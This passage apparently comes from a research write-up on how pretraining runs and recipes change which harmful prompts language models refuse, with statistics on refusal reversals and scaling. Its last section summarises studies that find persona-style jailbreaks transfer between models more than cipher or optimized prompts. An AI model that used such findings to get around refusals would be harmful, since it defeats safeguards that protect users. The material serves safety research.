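Some prompts reverse completely, working at least 90% of the time on one model and at most 10% on another. This almost never happens between two models from the same run. It happens for about 7 of the 3,212 prompts between a typical pair of runs from one recipe, and about 13 between a pair from different recipes. Prompts that reverse between recipes but not between runs of the same recipe would be good candidates for tracing, though the unusual educational recipe may account for many of them.

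Detecting such an effect requires several runs. The published variances imply that the non-refusal rate for one prompt typically varies by about 14 points between runs of the same recipe. With three runs per recipe and two models per run, the difference between two recipes on one prompt has a standard error of about 13 points. A 50-point change would be easy to see for a prompt chosen in advance, but a 20-point change could be chance. Averaging over a group of similar prompts, such as those that resemble code, would reduce this error if the variation between runs is independent across prompts.

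### Larger models and optimized prompts

The experiment can't show whether the pretraining run matters as much in large models. Chang and colleagues repeated the experiment with smaller models and found no consistent trend with size. The correlation was higher between models that shared a run than between models that shared only a recipe, by 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion. But when they counted harmful responses instead of non-refusals, the difference rose with size, from 0.064 to 0.165.

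Longer training could also change the result. OLMo 2 1B has the same number of parameters, and most of its pretraining data is DCLM-Baseline, but it trained on trillions of tokens. Its released preference-tuned version had an average correlation of only 0.671 with the DCLM-Baseline models, although the post-training recipes were nearly the same.

Repeating the experiment with larger models would take a lot of compute. Chang and colleagues cite a study that pretrained ten models with 7 billion parameters, differing only in their starting weights, and each took about 15,000 GPU-hours. Those runs could show how much pretraining varies, but separating the effect of the individual run from that of the training recipe would also require several runs on other data.

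*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* tested how well 33 attacks transferred between 20 models with public weights. Attacks transferred better when they were strong on the original model and when the two models represented harmless prompts in similar ways. Training one model to imitate another on harmless data alone also increased transfer, so the similarity appears to be a cause of transfer and not just correlated with it.

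Prompts that asked the model to adopt a persona transferred far more often than prompts written in a cipher. According to the paper, ordinary language uses representations that many models share, while ciphers depend on the quirks of a particular model. If that is right, the prompts that look most traceable to an unusual kind of text may also vary most between runs.

Similarly, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (Meade, Patel and Reddy) found that optimized prompts transferred poorly and inconsistently among 13 open models. Like any comparison of published models, this one doesn't show which difference between the models is responsible. Running the same optimized prompts on the 150 models would separate the effect of the recipe from that of the run.
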